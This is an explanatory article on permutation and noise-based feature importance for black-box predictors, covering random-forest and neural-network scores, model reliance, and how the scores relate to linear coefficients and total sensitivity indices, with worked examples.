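# Permutation and noise-based feature importance for black-box predictors

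## What is a feature importance score meant to tell us?

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a statistical or machine-learning model by how much they matter to its predictions. Analysts in medicine, credit and genomics compute them because the models that predict best are often the hardest to interpret. A neural network, for example, can estimate a patient's risk from their measurements without a short formula that a doctor could inspect. Permutation and noise-based methods score the inputs of such a model by experiment. The analyst disturbs one input, for instance by shuffling its values among the people in the data, runs the altered data through the model, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

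### A loan model and its mistakes

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. Its records form a table with one row per past applicant and three input columns: yearly income, age, and a yes/no flag for an earlier default. A fourth column holds the outcome, 1 for applicants who defaulted and 0 for those who repaid. Each input column is a feature, also called a variable, predictor or covariate. Income and age are continuous features, and the flag is binary because it takes only the values 0 and 1.

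A predictor, written f, is a rule that turns the features of a row into a guess at the outcome. Suppose f assigns a default probability of 0.08 to an applicant aged 31 with an income of 42,000 and no earlier default. If she repays, the squared error of that prediction is (0.08 − 0)² = 0.0064. If she defaults, it is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.8464. Squared error is one kind of loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Another is misclassification loss, which is 1 for a wrong yes/no answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over many rows usually summarizes how badly f predicts.

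The bank obtains f by training, in which an algorithm searches for a rule with low loss on a set of past applicants, the training data. Low loss on those rows is weak evidence that f will predict well for new applicants, because a flexible enough rule can reproduce the quirks of individual people. Careful analysts therefore compute the loss on held-out data, which are rows not used in training. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of predicting Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, which run from 0 to 20. On held-out pupils, a straight-line formula based only on the pupil's grade in Portuguese had a mean squared error of 16.0, and a neural network with all the available features had 8.9. These correspond to typical errors of about four points and three points. The same caution applies to importance scores because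 they are differences between losses, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends computing them on held-out data in most cases.

Treating f as a black box means using only the outputs it gives for chosen inputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a model treated this way as a closed system that takes in feature values and returns a prediction. The term describes the analyst's approach rather than the model, so the same procedure works for a formula with three coefficients and a neural network with a billion. The procedure is to disturb one feature in many rows, leave the rest of each row unchanged, and take the rise in average loss as that feature's importance score. If f has an average loss of 0.10 on the held-out applicants, and shuffling the flags among them raises it to 0.13, the flag scores 0.03.

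### Three questions under one word

People call a variable such as income or age "important" in several senses. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) credit Jiang and Owen (2002) with identifying at least three: a variable's impact on the fitted function, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and the effect on the outcome of intervening on it. They classify permutation scores as measures of accuracy. But accuracy can refer to one fitted model or to the best that any model could achieve with the same data, so it helps to ask three slightly different questions: which variables the fitted model f uses, what information the data hold about default, and which variables would change the number of defaults if someone altered them.

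A feature importance score can describe a particular trained model. If the trained f depends on income and the flag but not on age, changing every applicant's age leaves all the predictions the same, so age correctly gets a score of exactly zero for this f. Another bank may have a different f that predicts nearly as well but relies partly on age as a stand-in for income, and age would have a positive score for that f. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) starts from this possibility. It uses the term "model reliance" where others use "importance", to make clear that it is measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature.

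Whether age carries information about default depends on the applicants, not on f. Older applicants may earn more and default less, so someone who knows only an applicant's age could predict default better than by guessing blindly. Age may add nothing for someone who already knows the income and the flag. Both can be true at once, and we use the terms marginal and conditional distributions to distinguish them.

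A chart plots a thousand adults as dots, with height along the bottom and weight up the side. Across all heights, the weights range from perhaps 45 to 130 kilograms, with most people in the middle. This spread is the marginal distribution of weight. Among people who are 190 centimetres tall, the weights cluster at higher values, and hardly anyone is below 60 kilograms. The spread of their weights is the conditional distribution of weight given that height. The dots tilt upward to the right because taller people tend to be heavier, and statisticians call that tilt correlation. If weight were unrelated to height, the spread of weights would be the same at every height, and the conditional distribution would equal the marginal one.

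The marginal distribution of a binary feature is fully described by its prevalence, the share of rows where the feature equals 1. Such a feature might have a prevalence of 6 percent among all applicants but, conditional on low income, a prevalence of 15 percent. Shuffling preserves the marginal distribution and ignores the conditional one, so it can pair a height of 190 centimetres with a weight of 47 kilograms. When features are correlated, predictions for such improbable people are a main source of distortion.

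Association with the outcome takes the same two forms, on its own and given the other features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows with two examples that neither form implies the other. In the first, the outcome equals one feature, and a second feature is a noisy copy of it. The copy is informative on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. In the second, the outcome is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 otherwise. Either coin alone is useless for prediction, but together they determine the outcome. In practice, a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease at all, or whether a particular blood test is still necessary when the results of all the others are available.

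A model can use features that carry no information about the outcome and ignore features that do. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They gave it age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. One version of the calculation gave body mass index no credit because the model does not use it. Another version, which accounts for correlations among the features, gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues consider both results legitimate. They call the first true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that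 the choice between them should depend on the purpose.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model uses a feature that the other features make redundant, or one that is unrelated to the outcome. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, start by asking what makes a feature irrelevant, and one of their examples can be adapted to the bank. If the table lists income both per month and per year, and f converts the two to the same unit and averages them, then f depends on both columns. Yet the bank could delete either one, retrain, and predict just as well. Ewald and colleagues describe a model that subtracts a feature from its exact duplicate, although neither is associated with the outcome. Disturbing one of them raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, because the two no longer cancel.

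A feature's importance for prediction also differs from its causal effect on the outcome. Suppose the flag for an earlier default is merely a trace of disorderly finances. The bank's f relies heavily on the flag, which is informative even to someone who knows the income and age, but erasing every flag from the records would not prevent any defaults. If people earn more as they get older, and a higher income prevents defaults, then age influences default through income. An f that ignores age can still predict just as well, because income already contains all the information age provides about default. Raskutti and colleagues present this case in its simplest form, as a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. Intervening on X changes Y, but X is useless for predicting Y to anyone who can observe M.

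Zhao and Hastie recount a hospital case, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that shows how such a mix-up could do harm. A rule-learning algorithm, trained to predict deaths among pneumonia patients, found that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because existing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A high importance score for asthma would have been accurate about both the model and the data. But a doctor who took it to mean that asthma protects people, and sent such patients home, would have put them in danger.

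Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, complain that practitioners "routinely conflate" a variable's importance to a model with its isolated effect on the outcome. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) makes the related point that people often use importance as a substitute for causal analysis, even when they don't admit it. The confusion probably arises partly because the operation looks like an experiment in which we change one feature, hold everything else fixed and observe the result. But the experiment is performed on the model f, so shuffling an income column, for example, changes the model's inputs without changing anyone's income. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses separate terms for the real-world variable and the model input for this reason.

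We can therefore use a disturb-and-compare importance score to answer the question about the model, but we need further assumptions to use it for the other two. *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important for a good one, and that the score does not reflect the feature's intrinsic predictive value. Freiesleben and colleagues trace much of the controversy over such methods to a failure to separate the goals of auditors, who distrust the model and want to know how it behaves, including on unrealistic inputs, from those of scientists, who want to trust the model and learn about the world from it. Scientists need a method suited to that purpose, and even then they learn only about associations, not causes, unless they make additional assumptions.

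### One score for the whole table

Importance scores of this kind are global, meaning that they describe how f behaves on average over a set of rows. In scikit-learn's worked example, a linear model fitted to a diabetes data set explains 0.356 of the variance in the outcome among held-out patients. Shuffling body mass index lowers that figure by 0.176, and shuffling sex lowers it by 0.056. We can't tell from these drops why the model gave a high prediction for any one patient.

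A local method explains a single prediction, which is what a refused loan applicant needs when asking the bank for reasons. Chen and colleagues tested the two versions of Shapley values on this problem, using a model that predicted default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution and replaced up to ten, from the top down, with average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the ranking that was true to the model. The experiment did not test whether changing these features would have made any applicant more likely to repay, which is a causal question.

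A feature's global and local importance can differ sharply. For example, a flag for previous default may determine the prediction for the few applicants who have defaulted before, yet still get a low score under shuffling, because shuffling leaves the flag at 0 for most rows and so does not change their loss.

A global score also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Molnar and colleagues distinguish feature importance from feature effect, which is how the prediction changes as the feature changes. Analysts study feature effects with separate tools, such as plots of the average prediction against income. The importance score for income would be the same whether f predicted fewer defaults among high earners or more, provided that disturbing the column raised the loss by the same amount.

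## How did the method develop in random forests and neural networks?

Methods that score features by disturbing a model's inputs and comparing the results appeared in two fields at nearly the same time. In 1999 two ecologists added random noise to the inputs of a neural network, and in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman shuffled the inputs of a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees. Both fields already had scores computed from a model's internal parts, and these are still common.

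### Scores from inside a tree

A decision tree makes predictions using a series of yes/no questions, each about one feature. In the bank's tree, the first question might be whether an applicant has an earlier default, and the next, for those who don't, whether their income exceeds 30,000. Each point where a question divides the rows is a node, and the first is the root. Breiman and three co-authors described CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method for growing trees, in a 1984 book. As Ishwaran (2007) explains in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, the algorithm tries every two-way split on every feature and chooses the one that most reduces the node's impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are.

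For yes/no outcomes, the usual measure of impurity is the Gini index, which can be written 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters in the node. A node with 100 applicants, 20 of whom defaulted, has an index of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A split on the flag divides them into a group of 10 with 8 defaulters and a group of 90 with 12. The two groups have indices of 0.32 and about 0.23, with a weighted average of 0.24, so the split reduces impurity by 0.08. A feature's impurity importance, or Gini importance, is the total of these reductions over all the nodes that split on it, with larger nodes counting for more. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already computes the reductions while growing the tree.

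A plain total gives a score of zero to a feature that comes a close second at every node, because the tree never splits on it. CART's original importance score addressed this with surrogate splits. At each node, the algorithm also finds, for every other feature, the split that comes closest to sending the same rows left and right as the chosen split. Surrogates let the tree handle rows with missing values, but they also show which features could have replaced the chosen one. Under the CART score, age can receive a positive score in a tree that splits only on income. The CART score therefore partly reflects what the data contain, while the plain total describes only the tree that the algorithm happened to grow.

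### Breiman's out-of-bag rows

A single tree is easy to read but often predicts poorly. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined hundreds of trees by majority vote and trained each one slightly differently. For each tree, the algorithm draws n rows at random with replacement from the n training rows, so some rows appear more than once and others never. At each node, the tree can choose among only a few randomly selected features.

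The chance that a given row never comes up in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 0.37 when n is large. Each tree therefore misses roughly a third of the rows, called its out-of-bag rows, which serve as its held-out data. Breiman estimated the forest's error by counting, for each row, only the votes of trees that had not trained on it. He cited earlier evidence that such estimates are as accurate as those from a test set the same size as the training set.

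After growing each tree, the program shuffles the values of one feature among that tree's out-of-bag rows, runs the altered rows down the tree and records the predicted classes. It repeats this for every feature. Once all the trees are grown, it counts the votes for each row with a given feature "noised up", as Breiman put it, and compares the winning class with the true one. The feature's importance score is the percentage increase in the misclassification rate over the rate with all features intact. One forest is enough to score every feature because nothing needs retraining.

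Breiman tried this on a diabetes data set with 768 rows, eight features and two classes, using 1,000 trees. Feature 2 was by far the most important, followed by features 8 and 6. (In the data set's usual column order, these are blood glucose, age and body mass index.) He then checked the ranking by growing new forests on the top features alone, repeating each run 100 times with a random tenth of the rows held out.

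| Features given to the new forest | Test error |
|---|---|
| All eight | 23.1% |
| Feature 2 only | 29.7% |
| Features 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| Features 2 and 6 | 26.4% |

The paper that introduced permutation importance for forests contained a clear example of a high-scoring feature that an analyst could do without. Feature 8 had the second-highest score, yet adding it to feature 2 lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while adding the lower-scoring feature 6 lowered it by 3.3. Breiman explained that feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2. When two features carry identical information, like the bank's monthly and yearly incomes, the trees split on each about equally often, so both get the same positive score although a new forest needs only one.

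In his second example, a forest predicted the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from their yes/no votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate, and a forest that used only that vote had a test error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16. Both results indicate that the fourth vote is nearly sufficient, but they don't show whether it is necessary. Breiman did not report a forest grown on the other 15 votes, which together might have identified the parties almost as well.

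Breiman described the approach as "only a beginning", and he soon changed part of it. According to *Breiman's Method*, a page in SAS's documentation for its forest software, he and his collaborator Adele Cutler withdrew misclassification as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability that the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. Suppose 70 of 100 trees vote correctly on an applicant, and only 55 do after a feature is shuffled. The majority is still right, so the misclassification loss stays at 0, but the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.10. When a forest has hundreds of features, shuffling one will rarely overturn a majority, so a score based on misclassification will depend on a handful of borderline rows.

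According to SAS, authors now generally compute the rise in loss for each tree separately and average the results, instead of using the forest-wide vote. A feature can then have a positive score even if shuffling it never changes the forest's vote, because the shuffling can still make individual trees less accurate. Two programs can therefore both implement "Breiman's method" and report different numbers for the same forest.

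### Why impurity scores favour features with many values

Impurity importance remained popular alongside shuffling, particularly in genetics, where researchers used forest scores to pick a few promising markers out of thousands. Its main defect is that it favors features with many possible splits, because the trees use a brute-force search to find the best one. In a table of 120 applicants with 120 different incomes, there are 119 ways to split on income but only one way to split on the flag. If neither feature is related to default, the best of the 119 income splits will still tend to look better than the single flag split, because it is the luckiest of many tries. The problem is worse for features with many unordered categories. Two categories allow one split, four allow seven, and twenty allow 524,287.

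Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2006), in *Bias in Random Forest Variable Importance Measures*, measured the effect with simulated data. They trained a forest on 120 rows with five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They assigned one of two outcomes to each row at random, with equal odds, so a sound method should score the five features equally. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories. In a second simulation, they made the two-category feature informative, with a 30 percent chance of a positive outcome in one category and 70 percent in the other, but Gini importance still failed to identify it as the informative one.

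Permutation importance did better. When the outcome was a coin toss, its average was close to zero for all five features, as it should be. Splits that fit noise in the training rows don't improve predictions on out-of-bag rows, so shuffling the feature doesn't worsen those predictions on average. But the scores varied much more from run to run for the 20-category feature than for the two-category one, so in a single analysis a useless feature with many categories could outrank the informative feature.

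This happens because the biased search picks many-valued features too often and too early, which puts them near the root, where most rows pass through. Shuffling such a feature reroutes many rows at once, so the accidental gains and losses are larger. Ishwaran explained theoretically why position matters so much. He found Breiman's shuffling too complex to analyse in detail, so he studied a simpler disturbance for trees that predict a number. In his version, a row that reaches a split on the chosen feature goes left or right at random, there and at every later node. A feature's score then depends on the largest subtrees that begin with a split on it, and the nodes nearest the top of each subtree carry the most weight.

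Strobl and colleagues recommended choosing each splitting feature by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. They also recommended training each tree on 63.2 percent of the rows, drawn without replacement, because they found that drawing with replacement added another bias. With both changes, the scores no longer depended on the number of categories. The forest also predicted better when one feature was informative, misclassifying about 34 percent of new cases instead of 40. This improvement suggests that the bias had harmed the model as well as the scores, by making the original trees split on uninformative features.

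### Weights and noise in neural networks

Ecologists took up neural networks in the 1990s because relationships in living systems are rarely linear. *Artificial Neuronal Networks* (Lek and Guegan, 2000) collected work from a 1998 workshop in Toulouse, where researchers had used networks to predict plankton growth, fish stocks and ozone damage to clover. The networks often outperformed conventional statistical models, but they lacked coefficients that a biologist could interpret.

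Most of these networks had one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve, and a second set of weights combines the units into an output. The weights were the obvious place to look for importance. Let w_ij be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's method, published in 1991, gives input i a share of each hidden unit j equal to |w_ij v_j| divided by the sum of |w_kj v_j| over all inputs k. *NeuralSens* (2020), which describes a software package for analysing networks, notes that the final scores run from zero to one.

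In the formula, v_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. Taking absolute values also discards the signs. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* points out that an input may push the output up through one hidden unit and down through another. These effects should offset each other, but Garson's method adds their absolute values.

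The connection weight method, which the ecologist Julian Olden and his colleagues advocated, keeps the signs of the weights. It scores input i by the sum of w_ij v_j over the hidden units. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose income has weights 2 and 2 to two hidden units, age has weights 1 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −1. Garson's method gives income two thirds of the importance and age one third, while the connection weight method gives income 2 − 2 = 0 and age 1 + 1 = 2. If the hidden units only added up their inputs, the connection weight method would be right, because income would cancel and the output would be twice the age. With S-shaped units, income also matters because it determines whether a change in age acts on the steep or flat part of the curve, but neither formula takes the curve into account.

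The problem is worse in deeper networks. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that weight-based scores are unlikely to work well there, because a large weight leading out of a neuron means little when the neuron is inactive. Researchers have kept using these scores on small networks. For example, *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) applied both Garson's and Olden's formulas to networks that forecast radon levels in an underground laboratory.

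Adding noise to a network's inputs can measure their importance without examining the weights. Scardi and Harding (1999), in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*, trained two networks on data from Chesapeake Bay, an estuary in the eastern United States, to estimate how much organic matter its microscopic algae produce. One network had three inputs and the other had twelve, and each had five hidden units. Both outperformed conventional empirical models, but only the larger one was truly accurate. Scardi and Harding also included a sensitivity analysis, and later users credit them with what ecologists came to call the "Perturb" method. This method adds white noise (independent random amounts) to one input, leaves the others unchanged, and records the change in the network's error.

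The user has to decide how much noise to add. In *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* (2018), Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues, including Scardi, scaled environmental measurements from Italian rivers, such as elevation, to run from 0 to 1 and added noise between −0.3 and 0.3. Breiman's shuffling doesn't require this choice, because it replaces each value with another from the same column.

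### Which neural-network score is right?

In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven competing methods on one ecological problem, predicting the density of brown trout nests from the characteristics of a stream. Besides Perturb and a weight-based method, they tested partial derivatives, which measure how steeply the output responds to a small change in an input, and a "Profile" method, which varies one input step by step while holding the others at fixed values. The other three were stepwise methods. The classical version adds or removes inputs and measures the change in error. One improved version deletes an input's connections from the trained network. The other fixes an input at its mean value and measures the effect on the error, much as Perturb does after changing an input.

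They judged partial derivatives the most useful method because it gave the most complete results, and put Profile second. Perturb and the weight-based method ranked the inputs well but were unstable. The classical stepwise approach came last. Stability is a reasonable criterion, since a single draw of random noise can easily change a score. But a complete and stable method can still rank the inputs wrongly, and the trout data could not show whether any of the rankings was correct.

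Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made this objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. Nobody knows the true importance of the variables in real data, so they simulated data from relationships they had specified. The connection weight method recovered the true ranking with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other approaches. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the predictors correctly. Garson's method, the most widely used in ecology at the time, performed worst.

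Olden and colleagues judged methods by how well they recovered the simulated relationship in the data. But a network may learn that relationship badly, so a method could fail their test and still describe the fitted model accurately.

Fischer (2015) challenged this result in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, arguing that most of the systematic comparisons shared methodological shortcomings. In a new simulation designed to avoid them, Garson's method beat connection weights in every sample. The two studies therefore ranked the same two formulas in opposite orders, even though the right answer was known in both. A simulation can show which method works only for the relationships and the definition of importance that its designer chose, and the example with income and age suggests how easily a change in either could reverse the order. It seems safest to conclude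 that weights are an unreliable guide, rather than to choose between the two methods.

Other researchers randomised the data instead of reading the weights, but they used "randomisation" to mean different things. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* describes a significance test by Olden and Jackson for a weight-based score. The test scrambles the outcome, trains a new network on the scrambled data and records its connection weights, to find which weights in the original network are larger than chance would produce. It requires many rounds of training.

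Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) randomised an input without changing the trained network. Their "holdback input randomization" method takes rows that were not used in training, replaces one input's values with random numbers drawn uniformly from the input's training range, and measures the rise in mean squared error. This is close to Breiman's procedure, except that Breiman shuffles the existing values and so preserves the input's marginal distribution. The difference matters for skewed features. If most applicants earn between 20,000 and 60,000 and one earns a million, drawing incomes uniformly from the full range will turn nearly everyone into a high earner.

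### One method for any model

For a long time, the way analysts measured a feature's importance depended on the kind of model they used. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) lists several such scores: t-statistics for linear regression, connection weights for neural networks, and measures built into random forests. An analyst who fitted all three models to the same loan data could not compare the scores, because a t-statistic of 4 and a Gini importance of 12 have no common unit.

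Breiman's shuffling and the Perturb method do not depend on trees or neural networks, however. Forests conveniently provide out-of-bag rows, but any held-out rows can be used instead. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici made the point explicitly in the 2019 journal version of their paper on model reliance. They treated the work on forests and neural networks as one idea and defined their own score for any predictor.

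Shuffling became the standard form in general-purpose software. Breiman, Cutler and colleagues' R package, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, was rebuilt in July 2026, 25 years after the original paper. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in Random Forests® Classification* describes a permutation score based on out-of-bag margins, in line with the 2003 revision. The permutation importance function in scikit-learn accepts any fitted model.

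Impurity scores are still in use. ALGLIB's *Variable importance estimation*, part of the manual for a numerical library, describes them alongside permutation importance. One of the library's two impurity versions computes the reductions on out-of-bag rows instead of the training sample. Scikit-learn's forests still provide impurity importance as their built-in score, and the permutation function is a separate call. A published table of "random forest importances" may therefore contain either kind. Unless the paper names the function used, a reader can't tell whether a continuous feature ranks above a yes/no flag because it predicts better or because it has more possible split points.

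## How is permutation importance computed, and what does it equal?

Computing permutation importance requires a fitted model f, a table of rows with known outcomes, and a loss. The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the rows through f and compute the average loss.
2. Pick a feature j and shuffle its values among the rows, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the altered rows through the same f and compute the average loss again.
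4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, K times in all, and average the K losses.
5. Subtract the loss found in step 1. The difference is the importance score of feature j.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

As a formula, with n rows and π_k(i) for the row that supplies row i's new value in the k-th shuffle:

score(j) = (1/K) Σ_k (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i with feature j taken from row π_k(i))) − (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i))

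Shuffling each of 20 features 30 times on 1,000 rows requires 600,000 predictions but no retraining. Breiman shuffled each feature once, and repeating the shuffle only makes the importance estimate steadier. Scikit-learn uses scores where higher is better, such as accuracy, so it subtracts the shuffled score from the original rather than the reverse. A positive importance still means that shuffling made the predictions worse.

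### Four rows by hand

For one feature with values x = 0, 1, 2, 3, the model f = 2x predicts 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the outcomes are y = 1, 1, 3, 7, each prediction is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1.

There are 24 ways to shuffle four values. Swapping the first two leaves the loss at 1, because those rows have the same outcome. Reversing the column raises it to 21. We don't need to work through all 24 to find the average, because every row receives every value equally often. It is enough to average the squared errors for the 16 pairings of a row with a value:

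| Row | Receives 0 | Receives 1 | Receives 2 | Receives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| x = 2, y = 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| x = 3, y = 7 | 49 | 25 | 9 | 1 |

The entries add up to 176, so the expected loss after shuffling is 176/16 = 11. The importance score is 11 − 1 = 10. Dividing instead of subtracting gives a ratio of 11.

### The ratio form: model reliance

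Fisher and colleagues use the ratio, and define it for the whole population instead of a particular table. Draw two people, a and b, independently. Keep b's outcome and b's other features, but give b the value that a has for the feature of interest. The expected loss over all such pairs is the switched loss, e_switch. The ordinary expected loss is e_orig, and the model reliance of f on the feature is

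MR(f) = e_switch / e_orig.

A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. A value of 1 means that the loss stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature, though its individual predictions may. This distinction matters for overfitted models, discussed below.

Values below 1 mean that the model predicts better when the feature's values are shuffled. This happens when a model has the direction of a relationship wrong. If we replace f = 2x with f = 6 − 2x, the four predictions become 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the loss is 21. Shuffling lowers the loss to 11 on average, for a ratio of 0.52. Fisher and colleagues point out that such a model is usually a poor choice, because there is often another model with a reliance of exactly 1 and a loss at least as low. Here, predicting 3 for everyone gives a loss of 6.

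The definition involves two different people, but a shuffle can leave a row with its own value, and that row's ordinary loss pulls the average down. Fisher and colleagues therefore average only over pairs of different rows, which they show is necessary for an unbiased estimate of e_switch. In the table, this leaves out the diagonal, whose four entries are all 1. The remaining twelve entries add up to 172, so their average, the switched loss, is 14.3. The difference rises from 10 to 13.3 and the ratio from 11 to 14.3.

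The gap is large only because the table is tiny. A random shuffle of any number of rows leaves one row in its own place on average, so with n rows the ordinary score is too low by a fraction 1/n, which is 25% for four rows and 0.1% for a thousand. Computing every pair also takes many predictions, since a thousand rows make 999,000 pairs. Fisher and colleagues offer an estimate that splits the rows into two halves and swaps the feature's values between them. It needs only one new prediction per row, and no row can receive its own value. With our four rows in their original order, it gives a switched loss of 17. This estimate is unbiased but less precise than using every pair.

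For one model, one loss and one set of rows, the ratio and the difference rank the features identically, because the ratio is 1 plus the difference divided by the original loss. The two can disagree when we compare importance across problems. Recording an outcome in cents instead of euros multiplies a difference in squared error by 10,000 but leaves the ratio unchanged, which is why Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio. They concede that the difference is more stable when the original loss is small. If a model's loss is 0.001 on one set of rows and 0.002 on another, a rise of 0.1 on both gives ratios of 101 and 51.

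### What the score equals for a linear model

Under squared error, a little algebra splits the score into two parts. Let f be the prediction for a row before shuffling and f′ the prediction after it. The new error, y − f′, equals (y − f) + (f − f′). Squaring this, averaging over rows and shuffles, and subtracting the original loss gives

score = average of (f − f′)² + 2 × average of (y − f)(f − f′).

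The first part is how much shuffling changes the predictions, and it doesn't involve the outcomes. The second part depends on whether the model's original errors are related to those changes.

In a linear model, each feature contributes its value times a coefficient β. Shuffling one feature leaves the other contributions alone, so they cancel and f − f′ = β(x − x′), where x′ is the value from another row. The average squared gap between two random draws from the same column is twice the column's variance, so the first part is 2β² Var(x). The second part works out as 2β Cov(y − f, x), where the covariance measures whether the errors rise or fall with the feature. Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, chooses the coefficients so that this covariance is zero for every feature in the training rows. Only the first part is left:

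expected score = 2β² Var(x).

The line f = 2x is the least-squares fit to our four rows. The variance of 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1.25, and 2 × 2² × 1.25 = 10, as before. The other common variance formula, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, gives a variance of 1.67 and a score of 13.3, the same score we get without the diagonal.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved a version of this result for a model that equals the true average outcome. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, state it for a least-squares fit. Fisher and colleagues give a formula for any linear model, however well it fits, that keeps the second part of the result.

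The formula includes no other feature, so it holds whatever the correlations among the features. Correlations can still change the score by changing the coefficients. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two features that are equally correlated with the outcome. Suppose that correlation is 0.6 and all the variances are 1. If the two features are uncorrelated with each other, the best linear model gives each a coefficient of 0.6, and each has a score of 0.72. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, each coefficient falls to 0.32 and each score to 0.20.

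Because the score depends on the squared coefficient, a feature with three times the effect gets nine times the score. Hooker and colleagues simulated outcomes from a linear formula whose features were each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. By the theorem, a coefficient of 0.5 gives a score of 0.042 and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 0.375. A bar chart of permutation scores therefore makes the weaker features look weaker than a chart of their coefficients would. Changing a feature's units doesn't change its score. Recording income in thousands, for example, multiplies the coefficient by 1,000 and divides the standard deviation by the same amount.

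The argument extends to additive models, which sum a separate curve g(x) for each feature. Shuffling x shuffles g(x), so the score is 2 Var(g(x)) when the model equals the true average outcome given the features. Gregorutti and colleagues doubt that such a simple formula exists for non-additive models.

### Twice a total sensitivity index

For models with interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, the score has a more general meaning that comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs affect the output of simulations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, under squared loss, the permutation score for a model that predicts perfectly is twice a total index. For such a model, y − f is zero in every row, so the second part of the score is zero and only the movement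 of the predictions counts.

The total index of a feature is the variance in the outcome that remains, on average, once all the other features are known. It is zero if the other features always determine the outcome exactly, and high if the outcome could still vary widely depending on the missing value. Many authors divide the index by the outcome's total variance and call the resulting share the total Sobol' index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'.

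In the first section's example of two fair coins, the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, so its variance is 0.25. Knowing one coin leaves all of that variance, so the other coin's total index is 0.25, or 100 percent as a share. Shuffling a coin's column gives half the rows the wrong face on average, and each of those predictions is then wrong by 1, so the permutation score is 0.5, twice the index. The first-order index, also used in sensitivity analysis, measures how much the average outcome varies with one feature on its own, and it is zero for both coins. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) explains that the total index includes a feature's own effect and every interaction that involves it. Each coin gets full credit for the same interaction, so their shares add up to 200 percent. Permutation scores count interactions more than once in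 the same way, so dividing them by their sum doesn't turn them into shares of the model's accuracy.

Permutation importance is twice the index because shuffling both withholds the feature's true value and gives the model a wrong one, which it uses as if it were correct. In the four-row example, the best prediction without the feature is the average outcome, 3, for every row. Its loss equals the variance of the outcomes, 6, which is 5 more than the loss of f. Shuffling raises the loss by 10, so withholding the feature accounts for half of the rise and the wrong values account for the other half. A model given shuffled values can therefore do much worse than one that ignores the feature. On these rows, f explains 83 percent of the variance before shuffling, and the same measure (R²) averages −83 percent afterwards.

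According to Borgonovo and colleagues, half the score is the classical total index when the features are independent. When they are correlated, a shuffled value still comes from the feature's marginal distribution, so half the score is instead the variance the feature would produce if it varied independently of the rest. For example, the bank's monthly and yearly incomes each have a classical index of zero even when their permutation scores are positive. Recovering the classical index requires redrawing the feature from its conditional distribution given the other features.

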